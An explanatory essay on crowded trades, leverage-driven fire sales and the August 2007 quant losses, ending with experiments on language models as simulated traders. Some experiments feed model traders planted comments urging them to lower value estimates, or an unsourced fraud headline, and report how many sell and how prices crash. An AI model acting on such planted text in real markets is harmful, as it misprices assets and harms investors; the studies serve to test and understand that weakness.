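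Suppose good news adds $10 to the value of a share, but investors react slowly and the price rises only $4 at first. Momentum funds then buy, and each one pushes the price up by $1. Six funds would bring the price to the right level, three would leave it $3 too low, and ten would push it $4 too high. If six is the usual number, it makes sense for each fund to buy, and the funds will be right on average. But they won't know on a particular day whether there are three of them or ten, and if there are ten, they will own overpriced shares that they will all want to sell later.

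This describes the quantitative funds of 2007 better than the insurers of 1987, who were buying protection, not trying to correct prices. It fits some of the funds' positions less well, because three of Khandani and Lo's five factors measure how cheap a share is, which provides a rough anchor. When many funds buy cheap shares, they become less cheap. But nobody knows exactly what the right ratio is, so a fund could see the gap narrowing without knowing how much of the change other funds had caused.

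Managers also had a warning. Profits were shrinking on strategies like Khandani and Lo's test strategy, so managers could infer that more money was in the same trades. They would have found it much harder to infer how much of that money was borrowed, or how quickly the other funds would have to sell after a loss.

### How losses and margins feed each other

How much a fund must sell after a loss depends heavily on its leverage. For example, a fund that owns $800 million of shares on $100 million of capital has a leverage of 8. If the shares fall 1 percent, the fund loses $8 million, leaving $792 million of shares and $92 million of capital. To restore its leverage, it must cut its holdings to 8 times $92 million, or $736 million, by selling $56 million of shares. The required sale is the loss multiplied by the leverage minus one. After the same fall, a fund with the same capital but a leverage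 of 2 would have to sell only $2 million, so raising leverage from 2 to 8 makes the required sale 28 times as large.

If ten funds each hold the same $800 million portfolio on the same capital, they must sell $560 million between them, but each can see only its own $56 million sale. Stein pointed out that a fund can choose the leverage that is best for itself and still harm others, because it has no reason to count the losses its forced sales cause them. He thought regulating the funds' capital might help in some cases.

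Two months before the August losses, Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2007) set out a theory in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* in which lenders make this worse. In what they call a loss spiral, a loss forces traders to sell, which lowers prices and causes further losses. In a margin spiral, lenders respond to the price moves by demanding more of the trader's own money for each position. With a leverage of 8, the fund in the example above puts up $12.50 for every $100 of shares. If its lender raises this to $16.67 after the fall, the fund's maximum leverage drops to 6, so it can keep only $552 million of shares and must sell $240 million instead of $56 million.

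Whether lenders demand more margin depends on what they know. Brunnermeier and Pedersen assume that lenders want enough margin to cover the loss on a position in, say, 99 percent of cases. A lender who knows that the price is temporarily too low should accept less margin, because the expected recovery makes the loan safer. A lender who sees only the price may take a sharp fall as a sign that the shares themselves have become riskier, and will then ask for more.

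They give a numerical example in which customers want to sell 30 shares to traders who have $900 of capital. Bad news has reduced the value of a share from $130 to $120. At $120 the margin is about $30 a share, so the traders can just about afford all 30, and the price can stay there. But the price may also settle at about $91, where lenders require so much margin that the traders cannot buy enough shares to keep it higher. If the traders first lose $150 on something else, the price can settle only at a very low level. So a modest loss can have no visible effect for a long time and then suddenly remove most of the market's liquidity.

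Their formula for the effect of a loss expands into the same kind of series as the one above, where $g$ is the capital that a $1 fall in price uses up through losses and higher margins, divided by the capital that it frees because customers sell fewer shares at a lower price. The two spirals do more damage together than separately. If each alone gave a $g$ of 0.3, it would turn a 1 percent fall into a 1.4 percent fall. Together they would raise $g$ to 0.6 and turn the same 1 percent fall into a 2.5 percent fall.

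In 1987 these spirals mainly affected potential buyers. The insurers mostly acted for pension funds and sold because of a formula, but specialists and other dealers depended on credit. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite the SEC's finding that 13 specialist firms had no buying power left by the end of trading on 19 October. One New York bank raised its margin for some borrowers from 20 to 25 percent, and the margin on an index futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000 that month. These figures show that losses and tighter credit occurred together, but not how much further prices fell as a result.

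The loss spiral fits August 2007 best, because the sellers themselves had borrowed heavily. The evidence for the margin spiral is weaker, because nobody has published what the funds' lenders demanded that week. If the lenders had known that prices would rebound on Friday, they would have had reason to relax their terms on Thursday.

China's 2015 crash provides better evidence for the general mechanism, because researchers had the trading records of individual margin accounts. *Leverage-Induced Fire Sales and Stock Market Crashes* reports that investors sold heavily as their accounts approached the maximum leverage allowed. Shares that these accounts held in unusually large amounts fell abnormally and later recovered. Accounts financed by unregulated lenders contributed more to the crash than regulated accounts did, although they held fewer assets. The study shows actual investors behaving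 as the theory predicts, but it cannot confirm what happened at US hedge funds in 2007.

Even a fund that foresees the danger may not escape it. According to Brunnermeier and Pedersen, Long-Term Capital Management had estimated before 1998 that a crisis could raise the margin on top-rated commercial mortgages from 2 to 10 percent, so it negotiated loans with margins fixed for several weeks. Other firms with similar positions lacked this protection and faced higher margins, and eventually LTCM could not fund its positions either.

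### What the traders need to have in common

None of these effects requires traders to use identical models. The loss spiral requires only that leveraged funds hold the same positions, even if they chose them by different methods. The margin spiral can spread even between different assets. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, traders use the same capital to deal in several assets, so a loss on one leaves them less able to buy the others. Under the unwind hypothesis, mortgage losses similarly reached funds that owned no mortgages, through a seller that needed cash.

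Both Grossman's theory and Gennotte and Leland's depend on traders selling as prices fall, whatever calculation they use. A stop-loss order leads to such selling just as a copied put does, and in Shiller's survey more institutions had a stop-loss policy than used portfolio insurance.

A shared model matters more in Stein's theory, because it can lead many traders to the same opportunity at the same time. Yet a manager who knows that a hundred other funds follow the same model can better judge how crowded a trade is than one who believes his model is unique. Funds with separate AI systems could still crowd into the same positions. Investors who shared one system could wait for prices to recover if they had no debts and no obligation to sell.

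Of the four theories, only Gennotte and Leland's depends on investors making the same mistake about what shares are worth. Investors make this mistake because they all see the same price and cannot tell why others are selling, so giving each investor a different model would not necessarily prevent it.

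## Whether crowding can be measured before losses occur

In Stein's theory, a manager cannot tell how many others are in the same trade. Researchers with data on thousands of portfolios are better placed to measure this, and several groups have tried since 2007. They disagree about how similar the portfolios are and whether crowding leads to losses. Several also found that crowded shares do well on average, so a manager who left every crowded trade would probably have given up profits most of the time.

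### What outsiders can count

Most studies start with Form 13F. US institutions that manage more than $100 million must use it to report their larger shareholdings at the end of each quarter, and they have 45 days to do so. Researchers can then compare any two portfolios. Chincarini, Lazo-Paz and Moneta (2023), in *Crowded Spaces and Anomalies*, measure the overlap between funds $i$ and $j$ as

$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lvert w_i\rvert\,\lvert w_j\rvert}$$

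Here $w_i$ lists the fraction of fund $i$'s money in each share. The numerator multiplies the two funds' fractions share by share and adds the results. Each term in the denominator is the square root of the sum of one fund's squared fractions. Identical portfolios score 1, and portfolios with no shares in common score 0. If one fund has 60 percent in share A and 40 percent in B, and another 60 percent in A and 40 percent in C, they score 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69.

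Overlap doesn't show how hard the shares would be to sell. To measure this, Chincarini and colleagues divide the value of all institutions' holdings of a share by the average value traded per day over the past quarter. If institutions hold $2 billion of a share that trades $50 million a day, they would need 40 days to sell it all, even if nobody else sold. At $500 million a day, they would need four days. The paper compares this to leaving a crowded room, where the time needed depends on the number of people and the size of the door.

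Short interest is the number of a company's shares that short sellers have sold and not yet bought back. Dividing it by daily trading volume gives the number of days short sellers would need to buy those shares back. Short interest includes positions that Form 13F leaves out, but it is only a total, so the same figure could come from three large market-neutral funds or from thousands of unconnected investors.

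A fourth approach works backwards from prices. If many traders buy and sell the same group of shares together, those shares should move together more than news about the companies would explain. Lou and Polk (2022), in *Comomentum*, applied this idea to momentum. Each month they ranked shares by past returns, much as Khandani and Lo had, and took the top tenth (the winners) and the bottom tenth (the losers). For each share they removed the part of its weekly returns that followed its industry, the whole market, or the general performance of small or cheap companies. They then calculated

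$$\text{CoMOM} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_W}\sum_{i=1}^{N_W}\rho_i^W + \frac{1}{N_L}\sum_{i=1}^{N_L}\rho_i^L\right)$$

where $\rho_i^W$ is the correlation over the year between what remains of winner $i$'s returns and those of the other winners, $\rho_i^L$ is the same for a loser, and $N_W$ and $N_L$ are the numbers of winners and losers. The result averaged 0.092 and ranged from 0.037 to 0.241.

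### How similar are hedge funds?

*Hedge Fund Crowds and Mispricing* (Sias, Turtle and Zykaj, 2016) tested the popular belief that large groups of hedge funds buy the same shares, and found that their share portfolios were "remarkably independent". When the funds did buy the same shares, those shares tended to do well afterwards. The study found no sign, even in periods of extreme market stress, of the price reversals that would be expected if the funds had pushed prices too far. According to IPE, a magazine for pension funds, a related paper by Blerina Reca, Sias and Turtle found that hedge funds' holdings overlap less than those of other institutions and that hedge funds are less likely to trade on momentum.

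This is good evidence against the idea that hedge funds in general hold the same shares, but a low average can hide a dangerous cluster. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 funds hold identical portfolios and the rest share no holdings with any other fund. The 30 funds make 435 identical pairs out of 499,500, so the average similarity is below 0.001. Yet if those 30 funds are large and have borrowed heavily, one of them could ruin the others by selling. Clusters do seem to exist. *More Evidence That Hedge Fund Managers Share Information* (Whyte, 2020) describes research in which the portfolios of managers connected to one another overlapped by up to 50 percent more than average.

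Two funds can also make the same bet without owning any of the same shares. If one holds shares in ten cheap banks and the other holds shares in ten different cheap banks, their overlap score is zero, but both will lose money if a third fund sells cheap bank shares of every kind. AlphaBetaWorks' *Hedge Fund Crowding Update* (2016) calculated that a single factor accounted for half of the risk, relative to the market, in US hedge funds' long positions, and that three factors accounted for two thirds. AlphaBetaWorks called counting shares "misguided", which it had a reason to argue because it sells risk analysis. But the distinction between shared holdings and shared factors matters for August 2007, because Khandani and Lo's explanation of that week requires only that funds chose their shares by similar factors.

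### Do crowded shares fall further?

*Crowded Trades and Tail Risk* (Brown, Howard and Lundblad, 2022) is less reassuring about hedge funds. A 2019 version, which Swedroe summarises in *Crowded Trades & Tail Risk*, covered about 1,500 funds' long positions in US shares from 2004 through 2016. It measured crowding in four ways because there is no agreed definition. The shares that hedge funds crowded into earned considerably more on average than those they avoided. In a rout, however, the crowded shares fell harder than the rest, and funds with more exposure to them lost more.

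These results are compatible with those of Sias and his colleagues, because a share can earn a little extra in most quarters and lose a lot in a few. But there is less evidence about routs than about average returns. Only a few routs occurred from 2004 to 2016, so the estimate for routs probably depends heavily on the financial crisis.

Chincarini and colleagues extended the work to all the institutions that file Form 13F, from 1980 to 2021. They sorted shares into fifths by the number of days institutions would need to sell their holdings, a measure of how much they held relative to how much traded. After adjusting for exposure to the market, company size and cheapness, they found that the most crowded fifth beat expectations by 0.54 percent a month and the least crowded fifth fell short by 0.90 percent. Neither the number of institutions holding a share nor the percentage of the company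 they owned predicted returns like this.

They interpret the gap as a reward for the risk of holding crowded shares, but well over half of it comes from the poor performance of the least crowded shares, which on average earned no more than safe Treasury bills over four decades. Investors might accept a somewhat lower return on a share that is easy to sell, but it is hard to see why they would own shares for no extra return at all. A simpler explanation is that institutions avoided overpriced shares. *The Role of Hedge Funds in the Security Price Formation Process* (2015) supports this explanation with evidence that hedge funds tend to own undervalued shares and own more of the most undervalued ones. If skill at choosing shares explains the returns, a high crowding score is partly a sign of a good investment.

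Studies disagree even on the direction of the effect. Chincarini and colleagues also tried a ratio from an earlier paper by Zhong and others, which divides institutions' percentage ownership of a share by its turnover, and found that shares with a high ratio did better. Zhong and his colleagues had found that shares with a low ratio did better, by 14.5 percent a year. Chincarini and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the earlier paper counted only active mutual funds. That explanation fits poorly with their own data, in which the positive relation was particularly strong among mutual funds.

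Their test of crash risk is more relevant to forced selling. For each company, they removed the effects of the market and its industry from weekly returns, then measured how skewed the remaining returns were towards a few large falls rather than a few large gains. Shares that would take longer to sell were more skewed towards large falls in the following year. The relation was statistically significant over the whole period and since 1993, but not between 1980 and 1992. It suggests that crowding makes a share more prone to large falls, but does not indicate when a fall will come. The sample also excludes financial companies, where Khandani and Lo thought the selling of 6 August 2007 was concentrated.

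### A warning from momentum shares

Lou and Polk have the best evidence that crowding can be measured before losses. They divided 564 months between 1965 and 2011 into five groups by how closely momentum shares had been moving together, after allowing for the market's recent returns and volatility, and followed the strategy's performance after each month:

| | Least co-movement | Most co-movement |
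|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return, first year | 0.88% | −0.18% |
| Average monthly return, second year | 0.24% | −0.84% |
| Days with a loss of more than 1%, first three months | 8.4% | 22.5% |
| Weeks with a loss of more than 5%, first year | 1.5% | 9.3% |

Lou and Polk conclude that a large crowd of momentum traders pushes prices too far and that prices later reverse. Two checks support this. Between 1927 and 1964, when institutions owned few shares, co-movement did not predict the strategy's returns. After 1980, the reversal was much stronger among shares with high institutional ownership. When they defined a high reading using only the previous 10 or 20 years of data, as an investor at the time would have had to, the reversal was about as large.

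The measure would still have been a poor guide to when losses would occur. By definition, the top group contains a fifth of all months, which amounts to more than nine years of warnings. In the three months after a warning, more than three quarters of days passed without a loss of over 1 percent. An investor could reasonably have used a high reading to decide to borrow less, but not to choose which week to sell.

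The measure also works differently for other strategies. When cheap shares moved together unusually closely, the strategy of buying them went on to earn higher returns. Lou and Polk had predicted this, because cheapness gives traders a rough anchor in Stein's sense and momentum does not. So a high reading for cheap shares in 2007 would have been a reason to expect good returns over the next two years. That forecast could have been correct without helping a fund with a leverage of 8 survive the second week of August.

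Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke (2017), in *Institutional Crowding and the Moments of Momentum*, found no evidence that crowding by institutions explains momentum crashes. In their theory, crashes can in principle be of any size when traders respond to past returns by a fixed rule that ignores how many others are doing the same, but the strategy is no more prone to crashes than usual when traders allow for crowding. The holdings that institutions reported on Form 13F fitted the prediction for traders who allow for crowding.

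This contradicts Lou and Polk directly, and the difference in data may be the reason. Selling losers short is half of a momentum strategy, but Form 13F omits short positions, so traders could crowd into that half without affecting Barroso and colleagues' measure. Lou and Polk's measure has a different weakness, because shares can move together for reasons other than crowding. It rose in the 2008 crisis, when bad news hit financial companies and investors kept selling their shares. Lou and Polk count this as a form of momentum trading, since the shares had already fallen, but a sceptic could say that many investors were reacting to the same bad news. Lou and Polk's industry adjustment should remove much of the effect of that news, but perhaps not all of it in a year like 2008.

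### What the data leave out

Form 13F would have been little use in August 2007, even to someone who knew what to look for. When the heavy selling began on Monday 6 August, the latest holdings that every large fund had been required to disclose were from 31 March. The deadline for disclosing 30 June positions was 14 August, four days after the rebound. Chincarini and colleagues account for the delay by using the previous quarter's figures, which is reasonable for predicting returns over three months but not for detecting an exit that takes three days.

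Prices are available immediately, but measuring co-movement requires a long series of them. Khandani and Lo dated the first signs of unwinding to early July 2007. By 6 August, the unwinding would have covered about five weeks, or a tenth, of the year of returns used in Lou and Polk's measure.

Leverage is a bigger omission. According to Lou and Polk, researchers cannot observe how much investors borrow, what they sell short or which derivatives they use. Two funds can therefore file identical reports even though one has no debt and the other has borrowed so much that a small fall in prices would force it to sell heavily. A fund can also use a derivative that tracks a share to get the same exposure as owning it.

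Trading volume is also an unreliable guide to how easily investors can sell. Much of the very high volume in the week of 6 August 2007 came from investors trying to exit their positions, yet dividing holdings by that volume would have made shares look unusually easy to sell.

### Losses after 2007

Quantitative funds have lost money together several times since 2007, but shared losses do not always mean the funds were selling to one another. Acadian's *Misplaced Anxiety?* discusses the "quant winter" that began in 2018, when strategies of buying cheap shares suffered because investors were paying ever higher prices for fast-growing companies, and early 2021, when individual investors drove up "meme stocks", shares popular on social media. Acadian argues that quantitative funds suffered in both cases because other investors traded against positions the funds had in common, not because of crowding.

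Acadian manages money this way and has an interest in playing down the danger, but the distinction is sound. It also makes the measures harder to test. Funds with similar portfolios will lose money together whether one of them is selling in a hurry or other investors have changed their minds about cheap shares. A loss after a high overlap reading therefore doesn't show that crowding caused it. A quick rebound, as in August 2007, is better evidence of crowding, but it comes too late to be a warning.

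A case from July 2026 shows how little can be learned from the filings about a fund in trouble. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had bet on companies that supply chips, memory and data centres for AI, and against software companies. On 30 July, Faber (2026) reported for CNBC, in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, that both bets had lost money and that the fund was trying to meet its lenders' margin requirements. *Rise and fall of Situational Awareness*, in The Business Times, confirms that the fund sold most of its listed shares that day, many of them to the investment firm Citadel. Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, put the fund's assets at $45 billion at their peak earlier in July and around $10 billion after the sale.

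According to Protos' *Former FTX member Leopold Aschenbrenner’s $20B AI fund blows up* (2026), the fund's latest disclosure dated from 31 March and listed 42 positions worth $13.7 billion. It was four months old and covered only US holdings. The filing showed other investors that the fund owned Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave, each of which had fallen more than 35 percent in July when Faber wrote, but it did not show how much the fund had borrowed. Son cites reports of leverage of up to 400 percent. If that means positions worth four times the fund's capital, a 25 percent loss on them would have wiped out that capital.

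This was forced selling, but the evidence that it was also crowding is weak. Some investors studied the fund's filings for ideas, so others may well have held the same shares. But the news reports describe one fund's exit, not a chain of funds forcing each other to sell. Citadel also took over many of the positions in a single deal, so the fund did not have to sell those on the open market. Some of the shares recovered soon afterwards, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. That is consistent with forced selling having pushed prices down temporarily, but it could also have been an ordinary recovery after a steep fall.

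According to the reports, people made the judgements behind these trades. Aschenbrenner had argued in a 2024 essay that AI would require a vast expansion of computing and electricity, and only four people worked on the fund's investments. Investors who copied the fund's filings were following him, which may have been herding. Their own filings would have looked no different if they had all bought the same shares on the advice of one AI model. Holdings data therefore cannot identify a shared model. To find one, researchers would have to compare the answers different models give or ask the funds which models they use.

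## Experiments with language models as investors

Researchers can compare AI models' answers without knowing which ones investment funds use or waiting for a crash. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same set of trading decisions and measured how closely their orders agreed. They also put copies of three models into a simulated market to see how similar orders affect prices.

### Splitting a trade in two

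Suppose a share is worth $120 but trades at $100. A trader who buys because of the $20 gap pushes the price towards the right level, and Ross and colleagues call this the corrective part of the order. The rest, called the residual, is the trader's response to everything else, such as a recent price trend, analysts' opinions or a shortage of cash. They write the order of trader $i$ as

$$a_i = \lambda_i G + r_i$$

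where $G$ is the gap between value and price, $\lambda_i$ is the number of shares the trader typically buys for each dollar of the gap, and $r_i$ is the residual. If a model typically buys 1.2 shares per dollar, the corrective part of its order at a $20 gap is 24 shares. If it actually buys 30, the residual is 6.

A residual is not necessarily a mistake, since a trader may have good reasons to buy more than usual. What matters for the price is whether different traders' residuals cancel out. Say that each residual has variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two have correlation $\rho$, so their covariance is $\rho\sigma^2$. The variance of the sum of $N$ residuals is made up of $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances. Dividing it by $N^2$ gives the variance of the average:

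$$\frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2} = \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\sigma^2$$

The same formula gives the combined error of several judges. Ross and colleagues call $\rho\sigma^2$ a floor because adding traders cannot remove it.

They estimated the floor from 64 scenarios, which varied the gap, the share's recent momentum and volatility, and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario before calculating the residuals. A single model's residuals had a variance of 0.021, and the floor was 0.010. Averaging across any number of similar models would therefore cut the variance only by about half, which implies an average correlation of nearly 0.5 between the models' residuals.

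### Do better models trade more alike?

Across the 21 pairs formed by the seven models, Ross and colleagues found that residuals agreed more closely when the two models in a pair were more capable, as measured by a test of general knowledge and reasoning or by users' votes in a public ranking. Capability and having the same maker together accounted for 48 to 58 percent of the differences in agreement between pairs, depending on the measure of capability. Having the same maker had no statistically significant effect of its own. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from several companies would not address the main cause of the correlation.

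The link with capability is probably weaker than the statistics suggest. Each model belongs to six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data. Weak models may also answer more erratically, and random variation lowers the correlation between two models even if they have the same underlying tendencies. Averaging five answers reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it.

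There is even less evidence about whether sharing a maker matters. The paper lists scores for eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Whichever seven were in the panel, only three of the 21 pairs had the same maker, which is too few to rule out an effect.

A higher correlation also doesn't necessarily raise the floor, which depends on $\sigma^2$ as well. If $\rho$ rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while the variance of each model's residuals halves, the floor falls by a quarter. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability can affect both quantities. But they report one floor for the whole panel, not separate floors for stronger and weaker models, so their results don't show that better models create more risk.

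### The same model with good and bad information

In the simulated market, the share's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to $90 after two thirds. Each run mixed copies of one model with noise traders, who buy and sell at random. The models received recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and an estimate of the share's true value with random error.

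The price stayed closer to the true value as the share of traders that were models rose. When every trader was a model, the average pricing error ranged from about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three models but placed the smallest orders for each dollar of mispricing. The results show that traders who roughly know what a share is worth can make its price more accurate, and traders using a simple formula would have the same effect. The results are not evidence that the models could value a company themselves.

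Ross and colleagues then gave every trader eight comments each round, all claiming that the value estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling traders to use a lower figure. A model that followed this advice would lower a $120 estimate to about $92 to $96 and sell a share worth $120 for $100. The pricing error grew with the models' share of the market, until it was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Gemini traded in the right direction 68 percent of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 54 percent and Sonnet 42 percent. With neutral comments, all three models placed every order in the right direction.

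These losses of accuracy are mainly evidence about shared information. The comments told the traders what to do, and the traders in each market were copies of one model, so the results don't show whether a mixture of models would have resisted the comments. Ross and colleagues did not test people, who might also have believed eight comments that all agreed. They ran each setting only five times with accurate information and three times with the comments, always with a single share.

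The traders in their simulation also traded alike because they all started with the same portfolio. Whichever model they used, they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time and responded similarly. According to Ross and colleagues, this was the main source of the correlation that would remain between different models in their market. The shared starting portfolio resembles the overlapping positions of August 2007, and a greater variety of models would not remove its effect.

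### How many judges are ten copies worth?

A correlation is easier to interpret as a number of independent judges. The average of $N$ judges whose errors have correlation $\rho$ has variance $\sigma^2(1+(N-1)\rho)/N$, which is the formula above in another form. The average of $M$ independent judges has variance $\sigma^2/M$. Setting the two equal gives

$$M = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges are equivalent to ten independent judges if their correlation $\rho$ is 0, and to one if $\rho$ is 1. As the number of judges $N$ grows, the equivalent number of independent judges $M$ approaches $1/\rho$, so when $\rho$ is 0.5, a million judges are equivalent to no more than two.

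Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* that ten AI traders were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. All ten were copies of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They chose between a right and a wrong answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and did not forecast events. Each copy started with $100 and bet on its answers in a simulated prediction market, where an answer's price rises as traders bet on it. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, so the equivalent number of independent forecasters was 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4.

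Adding copies hardly helped. By the same measure, five copies were worth 1.41 judges and forty were worth 1.48. The market of ten copies favoured the right answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single copy. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the market did no better than a single copy, but not clearly worse.

Copies of a model make similar mistakes. How similar depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.54 at 1.0, with little change in accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from about 70 to 62 percent. The figure of 1.4 therefore depends on the temperature, even for this one model.

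The comparison between different models is more useful for judging whether a second opinion helps. Across four small models from different developers, the errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.68 for two copies of the same model. At 0.40, ten judges are as informative as about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges cannot raise that figure above 2.5. If two checkers with this correlation each miss 100 of 1,000 faults, they will miss about 46 of the same faults, compared with 10 if their errors were independent.

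Some of the correlation may come from the questions. Both people and models are more likely to fail on a hard question, and a test of common misconceptions contains many questions that mislead in the same way. Begin and colleagues did not measure how strongly people's errors correlate on these questions, so their result doesn't show that ten people would do better than ten models.

Begin and colleagues have better evidence about one cause of the correlation between copies of a model. Developers often finish a model by training it on pairs of answers, so that it becomes more likely to give the preferred one. Begin and colleagues compared a model called Tulu 3 before and after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one.

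The larger version was also more accurate, with an error rate of 22 percent instead of 32. For a judge who is wrong a fraction $p$ of the time, the variance of the error is $p(1-p)$, so the variance fell from about 0.22 to 0.17. But the correlation rose by a larger proportion, so the floor rose from 0.10 to 0.13. Someone choosing a single model would still prefer the larger version, even though adding more copies of it would help less.

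### Private hints and herding

Ross and colleagues gave all their traders much the same information. Hansen and Lee (2025), two Federal Reserve economists, gave theirs different information and found less herding than among people. Their paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeats an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London, but with four language models in place of the people. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time and can see what earlier traders did. Traders say what they would do after a good hint and after a bad one, and they are herding if they would join the majority of earlier traders either way.

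In the simplest version, following one's own hint is always the more profitable choice, because the price already reflects what the earlier trades revealed. People followed both hints in 46 percent of their decisions and herded in about 5 percent, while the models followed both in 61 percent and never herded. In a harder version, the price responds too slowly to earlier trades, so herding is sometimes profitable. People herded in about 6 percent of decisions, while the models again never herded and followed both hints in 97 percent.

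But the models often avoided herding because they mistakenly ignored the earlier trades. In one round of the harder version, four earlier traders had bought and one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 70 after a good hint and 30 after a bad one. With the earlier trades included, the correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way. Hansen and Lee used Claude to classify the models' explanations and found that two Claude models relied on the hint alone in 99 percent of cases, and Amazon's Nova Pro did in 66 percent. Meta's Llama 3 did so in only 4 percent, although it didn't herd either.

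Three of the four models therefore often made the same error, but because their hints differed, the error helped keep their trades different. A shared error doesn't always lead investors to make the same trades, and they can also sell at the same time without having misjudged any company.

In an updated version of the study, Hansen and Lee (2026) report that the models herded in 47 percent of decisions once their instructions explained when herding was profitable. The models' average expected profit per decision rose from 3.80 to 14.95 in the game's currency. An investment firm would have a strong incentive to give its models such instructions, so the low rate of herding found without them may not hold in commercial use.

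The models also shared a bias towards the usual meanings of green and red, which they had probably learned from their training text. When green stood for a good hint and red for a bad one, they followed both hints 99 percent of the time. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, this fell to 51 percent, and in a quarter of decisions the models would have sold on good hints and bought on bad ones.

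Hansen and Lee explicitly leave aside the danger that many traders use the same model, so the low rates of herding they found don't contradict the correlated trades in the panel of seven models.

### Copies that disagree

Even copies of one model can make different choices. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1 model decide whether to withdraw from a mutual fund with 50 investors. An investor who leaves gets $1, but the fund must sell $1.25 of assets to pay it, which leaves less for those who stay. If the fund's prospects are moderately good, an investor who stays gets $1.20 if nobody else leaves but only about $0.79 if 29 others do. In that case, staying pays more than leaving as long as fewer than 20 others leave.

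The best choice therefore depends on what the others do. In theory, everyone might stay or everyone might leave. When the fund's prospects were clearly bad or clearly good, all the copies made the same choice. When the prospects were less clear, some left and others stayed because they made different predictions about the other investors, even though they all had the same instructions and Anand and colleagues had set the temperature to zero to limit randomness.

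Simpler programs that learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds coordinated much better. Nearly all of them left the fund when its prospects were below a certain level and stayed otherwise. But when the fund could default and pay nothing, these programs left too often, because a few total losses had made them less likely to stay. Anand and colleagues conclude that the type of AI matters for financial stability, which seems right for a game like this one.

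The copies of R1 made more similar predictions about one another when each received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's prospects instead of the true figure. They then left or stayed according to roughly the same cutoff. In the herding experiment, by contrast, private information led traders to place different orders. The withdrawal experiment used one language model and three runs per setting, so other models may not disagree in the same way.

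### Markets with several kinds of model

A more varied picture comes from Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, who tested 15 models in a market that one of them, Cars Hommes, had used with colleagues in a 2008 experiment on people. Six traders forecast the price of a share over 50 periods and earn more for accurate forecasts. The share pays an average of 3 guilders per period, and cash earns 5 percent, so the share is worth 3/0.05, or 60. Its price in period $t$ is

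$$p_t = \frac{\text{average forecast for the next period} + 3}{1.05}$$

The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60, and about 98 if everyone forecasts 100. A mistaken forecast that everyone shares therefore nearly comes true, and the traders lose little by making it.

Some models settled on a price of 60. Others produced bubbles much as people had, with prices above 300 for at least three periods in a row. When Saxena and colleagues mixed different models, the same set-up could produce stable prices in one run and repeated bubbles in another. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the traders were models that produced them in unmixed markets.

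Advanced models that settled on 60 among copies of themselves began to follow trends when other traders did. This could raise their profits but also make prices more volatile. Hansen and Lee's seemingly opposite result comes from a game with different rewards. Their asset pays out its true value at the end. In the forecasting market, a trader earns money by predicting the price that other traders' forecasts will produce, so following a trend can be profitable even when the price is absurd.

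The forecasting experiment also suggests that a market with a mixture of models may not be calmer than one with a single model. Using different models can prevent all investors from making the same error, but in this market it also made the outcome harder to predict.

### One headline and hundreds of traders

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) estimates how many similar traders it takes to cause a crash, which the experiments above do not show. It uses a simulated market based on the answers of three models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Wang and Saxena told each model that it held 300 shares, and in half the cases showed it an unsourced headline saying that the company was under investigation for its accounting. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77 percent of the time. When the models sold, they nearly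 always sold all 300 shares.

Without the headline, the models behaved differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after the steepest falls if its position was already losing money, while Gemini often bought more after a fall if it had just bought its shares.

In the simulated market, a share is worth $100, and value traders buy below that price and sell above it. Each model trader decides every four minutes. With 100 traders based on DeepSeek, the fake headline made the price fall by at least 5 percent in 2 percent of runs. This happened in 30 percent of runs with 150 traders, 92 percent with 200, and all runs with 300.

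The speed of the selling mattered as much as its size. When Wang and Saxena had a program sell 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price fell only 2.6 percent. The 300 model traders owned 90,000 shares between them, but they sold them within about four minutes, or roughly 375 a second, which was too fast for the value traders to absorb. The price recovered within minutes.

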